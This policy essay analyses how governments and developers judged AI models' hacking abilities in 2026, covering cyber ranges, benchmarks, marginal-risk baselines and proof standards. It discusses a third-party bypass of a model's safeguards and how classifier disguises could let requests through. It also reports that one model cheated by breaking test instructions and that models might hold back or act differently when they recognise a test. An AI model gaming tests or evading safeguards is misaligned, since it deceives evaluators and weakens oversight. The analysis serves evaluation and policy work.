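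Twelve successes out of twelve is strong evidence of reliability in this set-up. If the true success rate were below about 78%, a perfect score would turn up less than one time in twenty. To succeed, the models formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges.

GPT-6.2 Astra scored 12 out of 12 on The Last Ones, but it might well have scored zero under the limit AISI had set for many of its earlier runs. AISI stopped those runs at 10 million tokens. At the median price per token, even Astra's $50 run would have used about 20 million.

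Several conditions limit what the result shows about real attacks. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) warns that the results do not reflect performance in public use. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, before OpenAI had released the model. OpenAI later told the Guardian that it had launched the model with tighter safeguards and extra vetting for people who wanted broader access.

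An error in the range's router also helped the models by letting them fake connections that appeared to come from inside the network. They could then reach protected internal services without first breaking into the company's outward-facing machines. AISI treats this as starting from "assumed compromise", as if an attacker already had access to the network. The test is therefore weak evidence that the models could break in from the internet, but better evidence that they could take over a network once somebody had let them in, for example by clicking a malicious link. The next version of the range will test the two starting points separately.

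Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines but no security team watching for intruders, so the test cannot show whether the models would have gone unnoticed for as long as fifteen hours. The network was also small, with no cloud systems or real users, so the models had fewer ways in but also less to search. A set of Windows protections did not work well in the simulation, so AISI had turned it off. The set includes Credential Guard, which shields login secrets in a computer's memory. The systems also lacked the latest security updates.

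Other conditions made the test harder than a real attack. The models had no internet access and no human help. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), AISI told readers to treat the results as "a floor, not a ceiling" and added that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

OpenAI had already rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top level of its own risk framework, and AISI thinks its own results support that rating. OpenAI says a model can reach this level either by producing working exploits for unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world systems, or by carrying out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. The Zero Energy range is relevant to the second criterion. AISI counts it as a hardened target, although this is debatable because Credential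 Guard was off.

The gap between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol was smaller on a different target. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, done with OpenAI, used 226 challenges based on real systems. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 (38%) and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15%). On the Zero Energy range, GPT-6 Astra had a perfect score and GPT-5.6 Sol scored zero. When a test has an all-or-nothing goal, a model that gets most of the way scores the same as one that never starts. An official who saw only the range result might conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was harmless.

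### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI has published several evaluations of Chinese models. In April 2026 it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, and NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* sets out the method in unusual detail. The testers used nine benchmarks, or fixed sets of problems, covering cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. They compared DeepSeek with two OpenAI models, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 mini, and with Anthropic's Opus 4.6. Some of the results were:

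| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private (abstract reasoning) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing software) | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 96% | 94% | 99% |

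CAISI used a method from school examinations, called item response theory, to combine the scores. It gives each model an ability and each task a difficulty, and assumes that the model's chance of success depends only on the difference between the two. When they are equal, the model succeeds half the time. On CAISI's scale, every 200 extra points of ability triple a model's odds of solving a task. DeepSeek scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 had more than ten times DeepSeek's odds on a given task. CAISI concluded that DeepSeek was about eight months behind the leading American models. DeepSeek cost less than GPT-5.4 mini on five of the seven benchmarks where CAISI compared costs.

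DeepSeek's own report had put the model roughly level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which had come out about two months earlier. Both reports could be accurate, because DeepSeek and CAISI used different benchmarks. The model did slightly better than Opus on the mathematics test in the table and nearly matched it on the science questions, but fell well behind on PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, whose problems are not public. A developer may have tuned its model to well-known tests, or those tests may have become too easy to separate good models.

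A US agency could choose tests on which a Chinese model does badly. CAISI says it committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results. That rules out picking the tests afterwards, although a list chosen in advance can still favour one side. The testers could also have run an unfamiliar model badly. CAISI used the settings DeepSeek recommended and reproduced the company's own score on GPQA-Diamond. Matching that score is a good check, but GPQA is a set of written questions, so it does not confirm that the software for the hacking and programming tests suited DeepSeek equally well. CAISI acknowledges that its scores on SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of differences in prompts, scaffolding and budgets.

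The cyber result is less reliable than the rest. CAISI gave each of the five subjects equal weight, and the whole cyber score came from a single benchmark. DeepSeek's 32% was an estimate from a subset of the puzzles. The testers also capped each puzzle at a million tokens, by their own weighted count. An equal cap is sensible for ranking models, but an official who wanted to know the most an attacker could do with DeepSeek would need a higher cap and a test much more like a real attack.

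CAISI has since come closer to addressing that question. In September it assessed GLM-5.3's cyber abilities specifically and, according to Fasano and colleagues, found them the strongest of any open-weight model.

### Missed ability and exaggerated danger

Tests most often understate a model's ability because of weak elicitation. AISI said that its range tests may slightly underestimate open-weight models because it had not tuned the tests for them. Its work on token budgets also suggests that a tester who stops at 10 million tokens may mistake a slow model for a weak one.

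A model may also recognise that it is in a test. A simulated company with no real users is fairly easy to spot, and a model that spots it might hold back, leading testers to underestimate what it can do. It might instead go further than it would against a real company because it has concluded that nobody will get hurt. The two Astra models succeeded completely in every finished run on Zero Energy, so it is unlikely that they were holding back there. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are harder to interpret. What officials may conclude when testers find nothing depends partly on who has to prove what.

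Simplified targets have the opposite effect and make a model look more dangerous than it is. AISI noted that its earlier ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts. A model could trigger many of them and still get full marks. A high score on such a range shows that the model can link many steps of an attack, but a real security team, such as a bank's, would have had many chances to stop it.

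Testing on old flaws can also make a model look more capable than it is. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits, but 39% on a version that OpenAI had rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. The model may have learned about some of the older flaws in training, or the new ones may be harder to exploit. Either way, the 39% is a better guide to what it could do with a flaw that defenders have just learned about.

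Testers also have to decide how to score answers that a model gets by cheating. Irregular found that GLM-5.3 broke its instructions in some tests (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). Counting an answer reached by a forbidden shortcut as a success overstates the skill that the test was meant to measure. A security official might still care about the shortcut, because real attackers don't have to follow the test's rules.

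### What NIST asks testers to report

NIST has begun to write guidance on these choices, but it is voluntary. The main document is a draft, AI 800-2, which NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced in January 2026, with comments open until 31 March. Its three parts cover setting objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. The choice of target belongs in the first part; the tools, budget and number of attempts in the second; and the scoring in the third. NAAIMES (2026), guidance from an international network of government AI testers, refers readers to the NIST draft for more on agent reliability, scaffolding and test environment set-up.

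A tester who followed the draft would therefore have to explain most of what went into a result like CAISI's on DeepSeek. The draft would help less with a dispute like the one in June, because it focuses on using automated benchmarks to measure what models can do. Amazon's researchers were looking for a way past safeguards and did part of the work by hand.

A simple accuracy score doesn't show how much a model's results depend on the number of attempts. *NIST benchmark reliability*, a comment from Princeton on the draft, urges NIST to make reliability an objective in its own right. Suppose two models both score 50%, but one always solves the same half of the tasks while the other has an even chance on each. After ten attempts at each task, the first would still have solved half and the second nearly all. A companion document from NIST, AI 800-3, recommends statistical models that often give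 a more precise measure of uncertainty, and applies them to results from 22 language models.

The newest draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), covers how to measure uplift, which is how much a model helps people, including experts. In November 2026, NIST invited comments on the draft, due by 22 February 2027. AISI did not measure uplift on Zero Energy, where the models worked alone. A model that fails alone may still greatly help a skilled attacker, and a test without people would miss that.

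## What a dangerous capability is compared with

To measure uplift, a tester has to compare how well attackers do with a model with how well they would do without it. The tester can watch people use the model, but has to judge what they would have used otherwise. In June, the government and Anthropic judged this differently.

### Three baselines

Officials could compare a new model with any of these:

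- an attacker without AI, who has only manuals, search engines and ordinary hacking tools
- an attacker with the models already available, whether on sale or free to download
- an attacker with the best model that a hostile state may privately hold.

The no-AI baseline is the easiest to set up, since a tester can have some participants work without a model. It shows how much AI has changed an attack overall, but fewer and fewer real attackers work without AI.

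Comparing a model with those already available is more realistic, but people can disagree about what "available" means. A criminal can pay for GPT-5.5, but OpenAI may notice the misuse and close the account. Nobody can monitor or cut off an open-weight model running on the criminal's own machines. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe thinks criminals could use such models to manage teams of hacking agents.

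Outsiders can only guess which models a hostile state holds privately. The security experts who wrote to the administration in June thought China's government probably had access to more than the public Chinese models, according to Newsday. The public models at least set a minimum for what it has, and *Red Lines* (2026) counts seven or more Chinese developers whose systems have "formidable capabilities". Comparing a model with what a hostile state already has fits Lutnick's warning about foreign military intelligence. Getting Mythos 5 would help Chinese intelligence very little if it already has a model as good, but a lot if its best model is a year behind. The comparison is less useful for assessing the risk from criminals, who would not normally have a state's private model.

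### A worked example

Marginal risk is the extra risk that one more model creates:

marginal risk = risk with the model − risk without it

The meaning of "without it" is disputed. Suppose one kind of attack succeeds 10% of the time without AI, 30% with available models and 32% with a new model.

| What the attacker would otherwise have | Success without the new model | What the new model adds |
|---|---|---|
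| No AI | 10% | 22 points |
| Available models | 30% | 2 points |

A government could report 22 points and a developer 2 points, and both would be right. The government's figure measures how much AI as a whole, including the new model, has helped attackers, while the developer's measures what withdrawing the new model would change. If a hostile state had a private model that succeeded 35% of the time, the new model would not improve that state's chances.

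A gain of 2 percentage points in attackers' success rate can still matter, because it means 20 more successful attacks per thousand attempts, which would be serious if the targets were hospitals. The gain may also be concentrated among a few attackers. If nine in ten attackers are experts who gain nothing, an average gain of 2 points means that the remaining tenth, perhaps beginners, gain an average of 20 points.

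The government's own test results show how much the choice of baseline matters. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (July 2026) compares that Chinese open-weight model with several American ones. One of its tests, ExploitBench, scores how far a model gets towards a powerful exploit for each of 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. The other consists of hacking puzzles.

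| Model | ExploitBench | CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 57% | 66% |
| GPT-5.5 | 41% | 71% |
| Opus 4.8 | 38% | 48% |
| GLM-5.2 | 21% | 39% |

On ExploitBench, Mythos Preview scored 36 points more than GLM-5.2 but only about 16 more than GPT-5.5. It did slightly worse than GPT-5.5 on the puzzles, though the difference could be due to chance. Mythos Preview would therefore seem much more exceptional to an official who counted only open-weight models as available than to one who also counted GPT-5.5. However, CAISI had switched off the American models' outer safeguards, so a criminal with an ordinary GPT-5.5 account might have got less help than these scores suggest.

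### The developer's argument

Anthropic and the experts who supported it used the available-models baseline. Their argument starts from the premise that other models can do what Fable 5 did after Amazon bypassed its safeguards. Anthropic's replication tests support this premise. The experts' open letter made the same claim, calling Mythos-class models "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. CAISI's puzzle scores fit that description better than its ExploitBench scores do.

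The argument also assumes that attackers can get access to the other models, which is plausible for GPT-5.5 because anyone could buy it. CyberScoop cites OpenAI's Daybreak as a comparable product that the order did not affect, but the assumption is less plausible there because OpenAI offered Daybreak only to selected organisations.

Anthropic's supporters conclude from these premises that withdrawing Fable 5 removes little risk. This is true if an attacker can get elsewhere everything a bypassed Fable 5 would provide, including anything a later bypass might expose.

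The last premise is that a restriction takes a tool away from defenders. Defenders had found these models useful. Fasano and colleagues report that Project Glasswing's partners used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. But this premise is hard to reconcile with the claim that other models are just as good, because if attackers can switch from Fable 5 to GPT-5.5 without losing anything, defenders can too.

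The best reply is that attackers ignore the export controls that defenders obey. Michael Daniel, who coordinated cyber policy in the Obama White House, made this point in CyberScoop's *Where's the Trump administration line on AI regulation?*. He doubted that a "small hiccup" for America's adversaries was worth the effect on defenders trying to follow the law. A defender may also lose time moving work to another model. These harms are real, but smaller than the harm of losing an irreplaceable tool.

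### The 2024 debate on open weights

American officials had already used the idea of marginal risk in 2024, in a debate about whether to restrict open-weight models. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, published a report on the subject that year, and its *Recommendations* concluded that there was not enough evidence on marginal risks to justify restrictions at that time, or to rule them out for the future.

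The NTIA advised the government to collect evidence on specific risks, compare it with thresholds, and consider intervening once the marginal risks substantially outweighed the marginal benefits. It also wanted officials to track the "policymaking runway", the time between a leading closed model gaining an ability and open-weight models gaining it. Restrictions on open weights work best during that period, because nobody can reliably recall a model that people have already downloaded.

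The debate in 2024 was about how much danger open-weight models would add to a world that already had closed ones. In June 2026 the developer of a closed model applied the same marginal-risk test, defending its model by pointing to other models, some of them Chinese. A mistaken release is easier to correct with a closed model than with open weights, because the developer can withdraw it later.

### Many small increases

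Suppose officials allow any model that raises the success rate of an attack by less than 3 percentage points, compared with the models already available. The rate starts at 30%, and five developers release models one after another, each adding 2 points. All five models pass because the baseline for each includes the models released before it, but together they raise the rate to 40%.

Each developer can reasonably reply that withdrawing its own model would achieve little. Withdrawing the fifth model, for example, would lower the rate only to 38%, because attackers would go back to the fourth. But a government that accepted this reply every time would never act. A rule that applied to all five developers, unlike an order against one, could prevent the total increase, provided that foreign open-weight developers did not fill the gap.

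Officials could instead measure every model against the original 30% and allow an increase of at most, say, 5 percentage points. The third model, at 36%, would fail. Over time, though, a fixed baseline would lead officials to restrict models weaker than those anyone can download for free. It also doesn't account for defenders' repairs, which may lower the success rate even as models improve.

It would make more sense to use both measures. The total increase shows when the danger is serious enough to need a response, and the marginal figure shows whether restricting a particular model would help. If attackers succeed 40% of the time and withdrawing a model would lower that by only 2 percentage points, the government might do more good by helping hospitals and power companies repair their systems. The NTIA made a similar point when it asked officials to consider whether they could deal with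 a risk better further downstream.

### Weaker models that know where to look

Confirming a flaw is much easier than finding it. Suppose a program has 1,000 files and one of them contains a serious flaw. A weak model and a strong model each recognise the flaw 90% of the time when given that file. But the weak model also raises a false alarm on 5% of the other files, and the strong one on only 0.1%. The two look equally good in a test on the flawed file alone. Across the whole program, the weak model would raise about 50 false alarms that someone has to check, compared with about one for the strong model.

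A weaker model that reproduces a finding may therefore be unable to make that finding on its own. ExploitBench has this limitation too, because CAISI gives the model both the flawed program and the patch that repairs it. The scores measure how well a model can exploit a flaw that someone else has found.

Published security fixes sometimes give attackers such hints. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes a test of the open-weight model GLM-5.3 on fixes that Mozilla had published for its Firefox browser but not yet sent to users. The model worked backwards from the fixes to the flaws and wrote working exploits for six releases of Firefox, at a cost of about $1,000 each. The exploits could have let an attacker steal files and passwords from a user who visited a malicious web page. The experiment does not show that GLM-5.3 could have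 found the flaws without the fixes, but the harm to victims would be the same either way.

The objection is weaker against Anthropic's tests because Fable 5 also had help knowing where to look. Amazon's researchers had given it code with known or planted flaws. *Concerning macrostrategic implications of Fable 5 export*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports Anthropic's claim that GPT-5.5 could find the same vulnerabilities with the same prompt. If so, GPT-5.5 had no extra hints, and the comparison was fair for that task. But it does not show how the two models would compare on code that nobody had examined. Testers could check this by giving both models the same unexamined code and counting the flaws and false alarms each reports.

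Skilled users can also make up for a weaker model. Security researcher Bruce Schneier's *‘Dangerous’ AI Models Are Coming No Matter What* argues that smaller, cheaper models can match Mythos and Fable "with more sophisticated prompting". Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that the security firm Aisle claimed its AI agents were already beating Mythos in several tests. Both claims support the developer's case when the attacker is a well-equipped professional team. A beginner who cannot write sophisticated prompts or build such agents may still gain a lot from a model that works well without them.

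### The same output, faster or cheaper

If two models produce identical exploits, comparing only the exploits can miss that one model is more dangerous because it works faster. Suppose a company installs a security fix three days after its release. A model that needs a week to write the exploit finishes too late to help an attacker break into that company, while one that needs two hours gives the attacker almost three days.

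Will Loucks, an intelligence official at the Office of the National Cyber Director, said in July that faster, more numerous attacks can be threatening even if they are no more sophisticated, because defenders have to sort through alerts more quickly. John Hopper of SpecterOps said that the longer an AI agent can work without help, the more agents one person can run at once. Neither effect would show up in a list of which models succeeded.

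These considerations do not always count against the new model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared costs on tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, and the open-weight GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. A criminal with little money would do better with GLM-5.2 for tasks like these, and withdrawing Opus 4.6 would make little difference.

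It was also unclear in July how much AI had helped attackers in practice. Daniel, who now runs an association through which companies share information about cyber threats, said its members saw AI making attacks faster and slightly larger in scale, but had not yet seen the flood of attacks that analysts had warned about. His account is useful evidence about the models of early 2026, but less useful for judging the stronger ones that came later.

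A fair replication would record the time, cost and human effort that each model needed. If Fable 5 were much quicker or cheaper than the others, the government would have evidence of uplift even though the outputs matched.

### The argument from absolute capability

Officials could instead judge a model only by what it can do, without comparing it with other models. A model that can help to shut down a bank would then count as dangerous however many similar models exist. One reason for this absolute test is that the government is responsible for the total risk to the country, not just the risk that each new model adds. Another is that officials would not have to estimate what every attacker already has. The executive order's secret threshold seems to be an absolute test, though officials could raise it as ordinary models improve.

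Anthropic had given officials good reason to judge Mythos this way. It presented Mythos Preview as the first model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish on its own. Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* describes Mythos 5 as the version without safeguards and notes that Anthropic had decided it was too great a cyber risk for public release. An official who had heard these warnings might well be suspicious when Anthropic said that weaker models could do everything the bypass had exposed.

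Anthropic replies that its warnings were about Mythos without safeguards, whereas the public had access to Fable 5. That makes the company's two positions consistent, but the distinction matters only if the safeguards hold.

The reply also does not support keeping Mythos 5 in use, so Anthropic's case for doing so had to depend mainly on who could use the model. The replication tests covered Fable 5 and could not show that the partners using Mythos 5 were trustworthy.

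An absolute test has to apply to every model that exceeds its threshold. Officials said in June that no other model surpassed the bar Mythos had set. Axios reported later that month that OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber outperformed Mythos 5 on key benchmarks. The benchmarks may not measure what worried officials, but if GPT-5.5-Cyber was as capable, the argument for restricting Mythos 5 also applied to it. The government's request that OpenAI limit the launch of GPT-5.6 was a step towards treating the two companies alike.

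### How fast the baseline moves

The models available to an attacker changed while the June order was in force. Zhipu released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, four days after Lutnick's letter. CAISI judged it was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time, with cyber abilities similar to those of Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February.

AISI reached a similar result with its own tests. On 70 short cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks it was nearly seven months behind, though AISI had fewer of these and considered them weaker evidence. AISI put the overall gap at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. It warned that open-weight models might not repeat the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in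 April.

NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) presents the results of CAISI and AISI's joint test of Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July. Shen (2026) reports in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2%.

The next releases were much stronger. In August, Zhipu thought GLM-5.3 was so good at hacking that it delayed publishing the model's weights for two weeks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, and beat Fable 5. By late September, Fasano and colleagues thought that models with abilities similar to Mythos Preview's had arrived.

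Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, just under five months after Anthropic released Mythos 5. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, found that the two models performed similarly on its new cyber ranges. Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*, reports that Kimi completed the attack on a small company network in 3 of 10 attempts and Mythos 5 in 2 of 10. On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 never did. Neither model completed Zero Energy. Ten attempts are too few to show which model is better, or to rule out a sizeable difference between them. But Kimi refused none of the tasks, and each success cost about $42, so an attacker who downloaded it would not need a jailbreak or much money.

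Other measures give different gaps. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used an index from the research group Epoch AI and found in October that GLM-5.3 was at the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average gap of four months for general ability, as of May. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) also measured general ability and found that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out. By 3 December the gap had grown to 93 days because no better open-weight model had been released. Raschka counted only models that the public could use, so private models may be further ahead.

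The choice of test also affects the measured gap, as it did with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Zhipu rated GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI ran its own software test, which the model could not have seen in training, and found GLM-5.2 well below the older Opus 4.6. An official who relied on well-known public tests might therefore underestimate the gap.

If the gap is about five months, restricting a leading American model can delay attackers by roughly that long, until they can download a similar one. A piece in Lawfare called trying to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and argued that governments should concentrate on improving security. Daniel also thought the delay too short to justify a restriction. But a few months can be valuable if defenders use them well. Glasswing's partners found their 10,000 vulnerabilities while Anthropic was keeping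 Mythos Preview from the public. The June order was less useful to defenders because it led Anthropic to switch off the new models for them too.

Officials who restrict a model therefore need to record which models they compared it with and when, and to repeat the comparison every few months. A finding that Mythos 5 was far ahead of anything an attacker could download would have been reasonable in June but out of date by December. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the White House's voluntary testing framework does not yet cover open-weight models. CAISI tests some of them separately, and its results would have to reach whoever decides whether to keep a restriction.

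## How much proof is needed, and from whom

Even with a careful comparison between models, officials in June would still have had to decide how sure they needed to be before acting. Amazon's researchers proved that Fable 5's safeguards had a gap by getting through them once. Anthropic could not prove that no worse gap existed, because however many attacks had failed, the next one might succeed.

Proving that a model lacks a capability is just as hard. METR (2026), a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents, tested Mythos 5 before its release on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. METR hoped to set an upper limit on the model's abilities quickly. But Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model METR had tested could solve, and METR concluded that it couldn't set a limit without writing more hard tasks. It still judged that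 the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it based this judgment partly on trends in earlier models and a little information from Anthropic.

### The rule of three

Failed attacks are still evidence, and statisticians have a quick way to work out how much they prove. Suppose an attack has the same unknown chance p of working on every try, and the tries are independent. The chance that n tries all fail is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the highest success rate that is still reasonably compatible with n failures:

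p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, a tester whose 1,000 attacks all fail can be 95% confident that the success rate is below 3/1,000, or 0.3%. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

An attacker who made 1,000 attempts at a success rate of 0.3% would have a 95% chance of getting through at least once. Testers would need about three million failed attempts in a row to show that the rate is below one in a million, and no number of failed attempts would show that it is zero.

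Real attackers also break the rule's assumptions. A tester who makes 1,000 random guesses at a lock with 10,000 combinations has about a 90% chance of never opening it. If every guess fails, the tester would report a success rate below 0.3%, which is correct, since the true rate is 0.01% per guess. But a burglar who tries the combinations in order will open the lock within 10,000 tries, and if the burglar posts the combination online, anyone who sees it can open the lock on the first try.

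People who attack AI models learn from each refusal and build on prompts that nearly worked, so their attempts are not independent and their chances improve as they go. They can also share a prompt that works. A tester's success rate therefore depends on how the tester searched, and it may be a poor guide to what a more patient or inventive attacker would achieve.

The rule is even harder to apply to Anthropic's claim that testers found no universal jailbreak of Fable 5 in thousands of hours, because an hour of work is not a single try. Even if the testers spent 3,000 hours and each hour counted as one independent try, the rule would still allow a rate of one universal jailbreak per 1,000 hours. A hundred equally skilled attackers could work that many hours in two days. Anthropic reported on 30 June that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, but by then the public had been able to use Fable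 5 for only about three days.

### What one bypass implies about others

Since Amazon's researchers found a bypass within two days, it was reasonable to expect others. A single discovery is little evidence of how many there are, but two teams working separately could estimate the total with a method ecologists use to count fish in a lake. Suppose each team finds ten bypasses and five of them are on both lists. The estimated total is 10 × 10 / 5, or 20. If only one is on both lists, the estimate rises to 100. The method assumes that every bypass is equally easy to find. Some will be much harder to find, so the true total is probably higher.

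Officials might have been able to make a rough version of this comparison in June, if the five other companies that contacted them had indeed found workarounds. If all five had found the same technique as Amazon, fixing it would have removed much of the immediate danger. Five new techniques would have suggested that many more remained undiscovered.

What the bypasses expose matters more. Anthropic calls a bypass "minor" if it lets through requests that are probably harmless, or sometimes ambiguous ones, but does not allow clearly harmful behaviour. It classed every bypass of Fable 5 reported by 30 June as minor. Suppose a classifier scores the danger of each request from 0 to 100 and blocks anything above 20. A routine code review scores 30, so the classifier blocks it as a precaution, while a request to build a complete attack scores 90. A disguise that lowers any request's score by 15 points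 would get the code review through at 15 but leave the attack blocked at 75. A better disguise that completely hid a request's purpose might get both through.

If testers see only the code review request get through, they cannot tell which kind of disguise they have. They can find out by trying the same technique on increasingly dangerous requests until it stops working. Anthropic reports that Amazon's technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but does not report how many dangerous requests were tried. That number would have been more useful to officials than another list of models that could reproduce the original result.

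### The premise that connects Fable to Mythos

Some of the government's defenders went from the failure of one safeguard to the exposure of the full model. Their argument can be set out in steps:

1. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model.
2. That model has dangerous capabilities.
3. Amazon's researchers got past a safeguard that separates the public from those capabilities.
4. Anyone who gets past that safeguard can reach the dangerous capabilities.
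5. Therefore, the public can reach them.

Anthropic agreed with the first three steps. The argument depends on the fourth, which Amazon's finding does not establish. Fable 5 had several safeguards, and its classifiers could fail on a borderline request while still blocking a worse one. The fourth step would be true if Fable 5 had a single safeguard that either worked or didn't.

The benefit of using several safeguards depends on how often they fail together. Suppose a model has three layers of protection and each misses one harmful request in ten. If the layers fail independently, only one request in a thousand will get past all three. If they all miss the same requests, because the same trick works on every layer, one in ten will. Anthropic describes its approach as layers that are imperfect alone but make misuse very difficult in combination. That is a good design, but readers can't judge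 how much protection it provides without knowing how often the layers fail on the same requests.

Officials could replace the fourth step with a forecast that someone would soon find a bypass that did reach the dangerous capabilities, so they did not need to claim that the full model was already exposed. Amazon's quick success makes this forecast more believable, and the press reported that officials expected worse jailbreaks soon. But forecasts range from nearly certain to barely possible, so officials also have to decide how likely the harm must be before they act.

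### When a small probability is enough

A simple rule is to restrict a model when the expected loss is greater than the cost of restricting it:

p × L > C

Here p is the probability of the harm, L is the loss the restriction would prevent, and C is the loss it would cause. Suppose p is 5% and C is 1 unit.

| Preventable loss (L) | Expected loss at 5% | Cost (C) | Restrict? | Lowest probability that justifies restricting |
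|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 1 | Yes | just over 1% |
| 5 | 0.25 | 1 | No | just over 20% |

Two people can therefore agree that the chance of harm is 5% and still disagree about what to do. An official who imagines an attack on the banking system might put the preventable loss at 100. Anthropic might put it at 5, because it believes attackers could do most of the same damage with other models. More tests of how often the bypass works would not settle this disagreement.

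Someone who is unsure about the loss should often side with the official. Suppose another official thinks there is an 80% chance that the loss is 5 and a 20% chance that it is 100. The average loss is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 100, or 24. Multiplying this by 5% gives 1.2, which is more than the cost. This official would be right to restrict the model despite believing that Anthropic was probably right about the stakes.

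But the rule is easy to abuse. Anybody who imagines a big enough disaster can justify a restriction on almost no evidence, so officials should have to support their estimates of both the loss and its probability. They also have to count all the harm the restriction would do, including any attacks that defenders would have stopped with the model's help.

A short pause is less disruptive than a long one, but it also prevents less harm unless officials use it to learn something. In the example, a pause of a few days would be worthwhile for tests that could show whether the loss is closer to 5 or to 100. If the tests pointed to 5, the restriction would no longer be justified.

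### The standards developers set themselves

Developers have also acted on small or unknown probabilities. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections against misuse and against theft of its weights. The company's safety policy required these protections once a model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could do this, but it added the protections because it could no longer clearly rule out the possibility, as it had for earlier models.

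OpenAI made a similar decision two months later. It classified ChatGPT agent, a system that could browse the web and carry out tasks for a user, as "High" capability in biology and chemistry. The company said it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it applied the safeguards for that level as a precaution.

In both cases, the developer counted uncertain results against the model, effectively putting the burden of proof on itself. But both companies still released their products. When they couldn't prove safety, they had to add safeguards, which was far less burdensome than withdrawing the product.

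Anthropic's current policy has fewer fixed triggers and relies more on the company making a strong overall argument, in published risk reports, that the danger is low. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger thezvi describes a complaint by the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin that the new version drops the company's commitments to slow down or stop on its own if it cannot give enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. A rule written in 2023 may indeed be a poor fit for a model built in 2026, but a flexible policy lets the company that wants to release the model decide how much doubt is acceptable. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* lists new thresholds for two of the dangers it covers: automated AI research and novel biological or chemical weapons.

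OpenAI's "Critical" cyber rating for GPT-6.2 Astra rests on much firmer evidence than the 2025 decisions did. The model's perfect score on AISI's Zero Energy range proves that it has the capability, at least against a network with some standard protections switched off.

OpenAI nevertheless launched GPT-6.2 Astra, with tighter safeguards. It accepted that the model was extremely dangerous without safeguards but judged it safe enough to sell with them. Anthropic had made the same judgment about Fable 5.

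### Precaution by a company and by a state

An official might reasonably wonder why Anthropic objected in June to the kind of reasoning it had used a year earlier. If a company can add protections because it cannot rule out a danger, perhaps a government should be able to restrict a model for the same reason.

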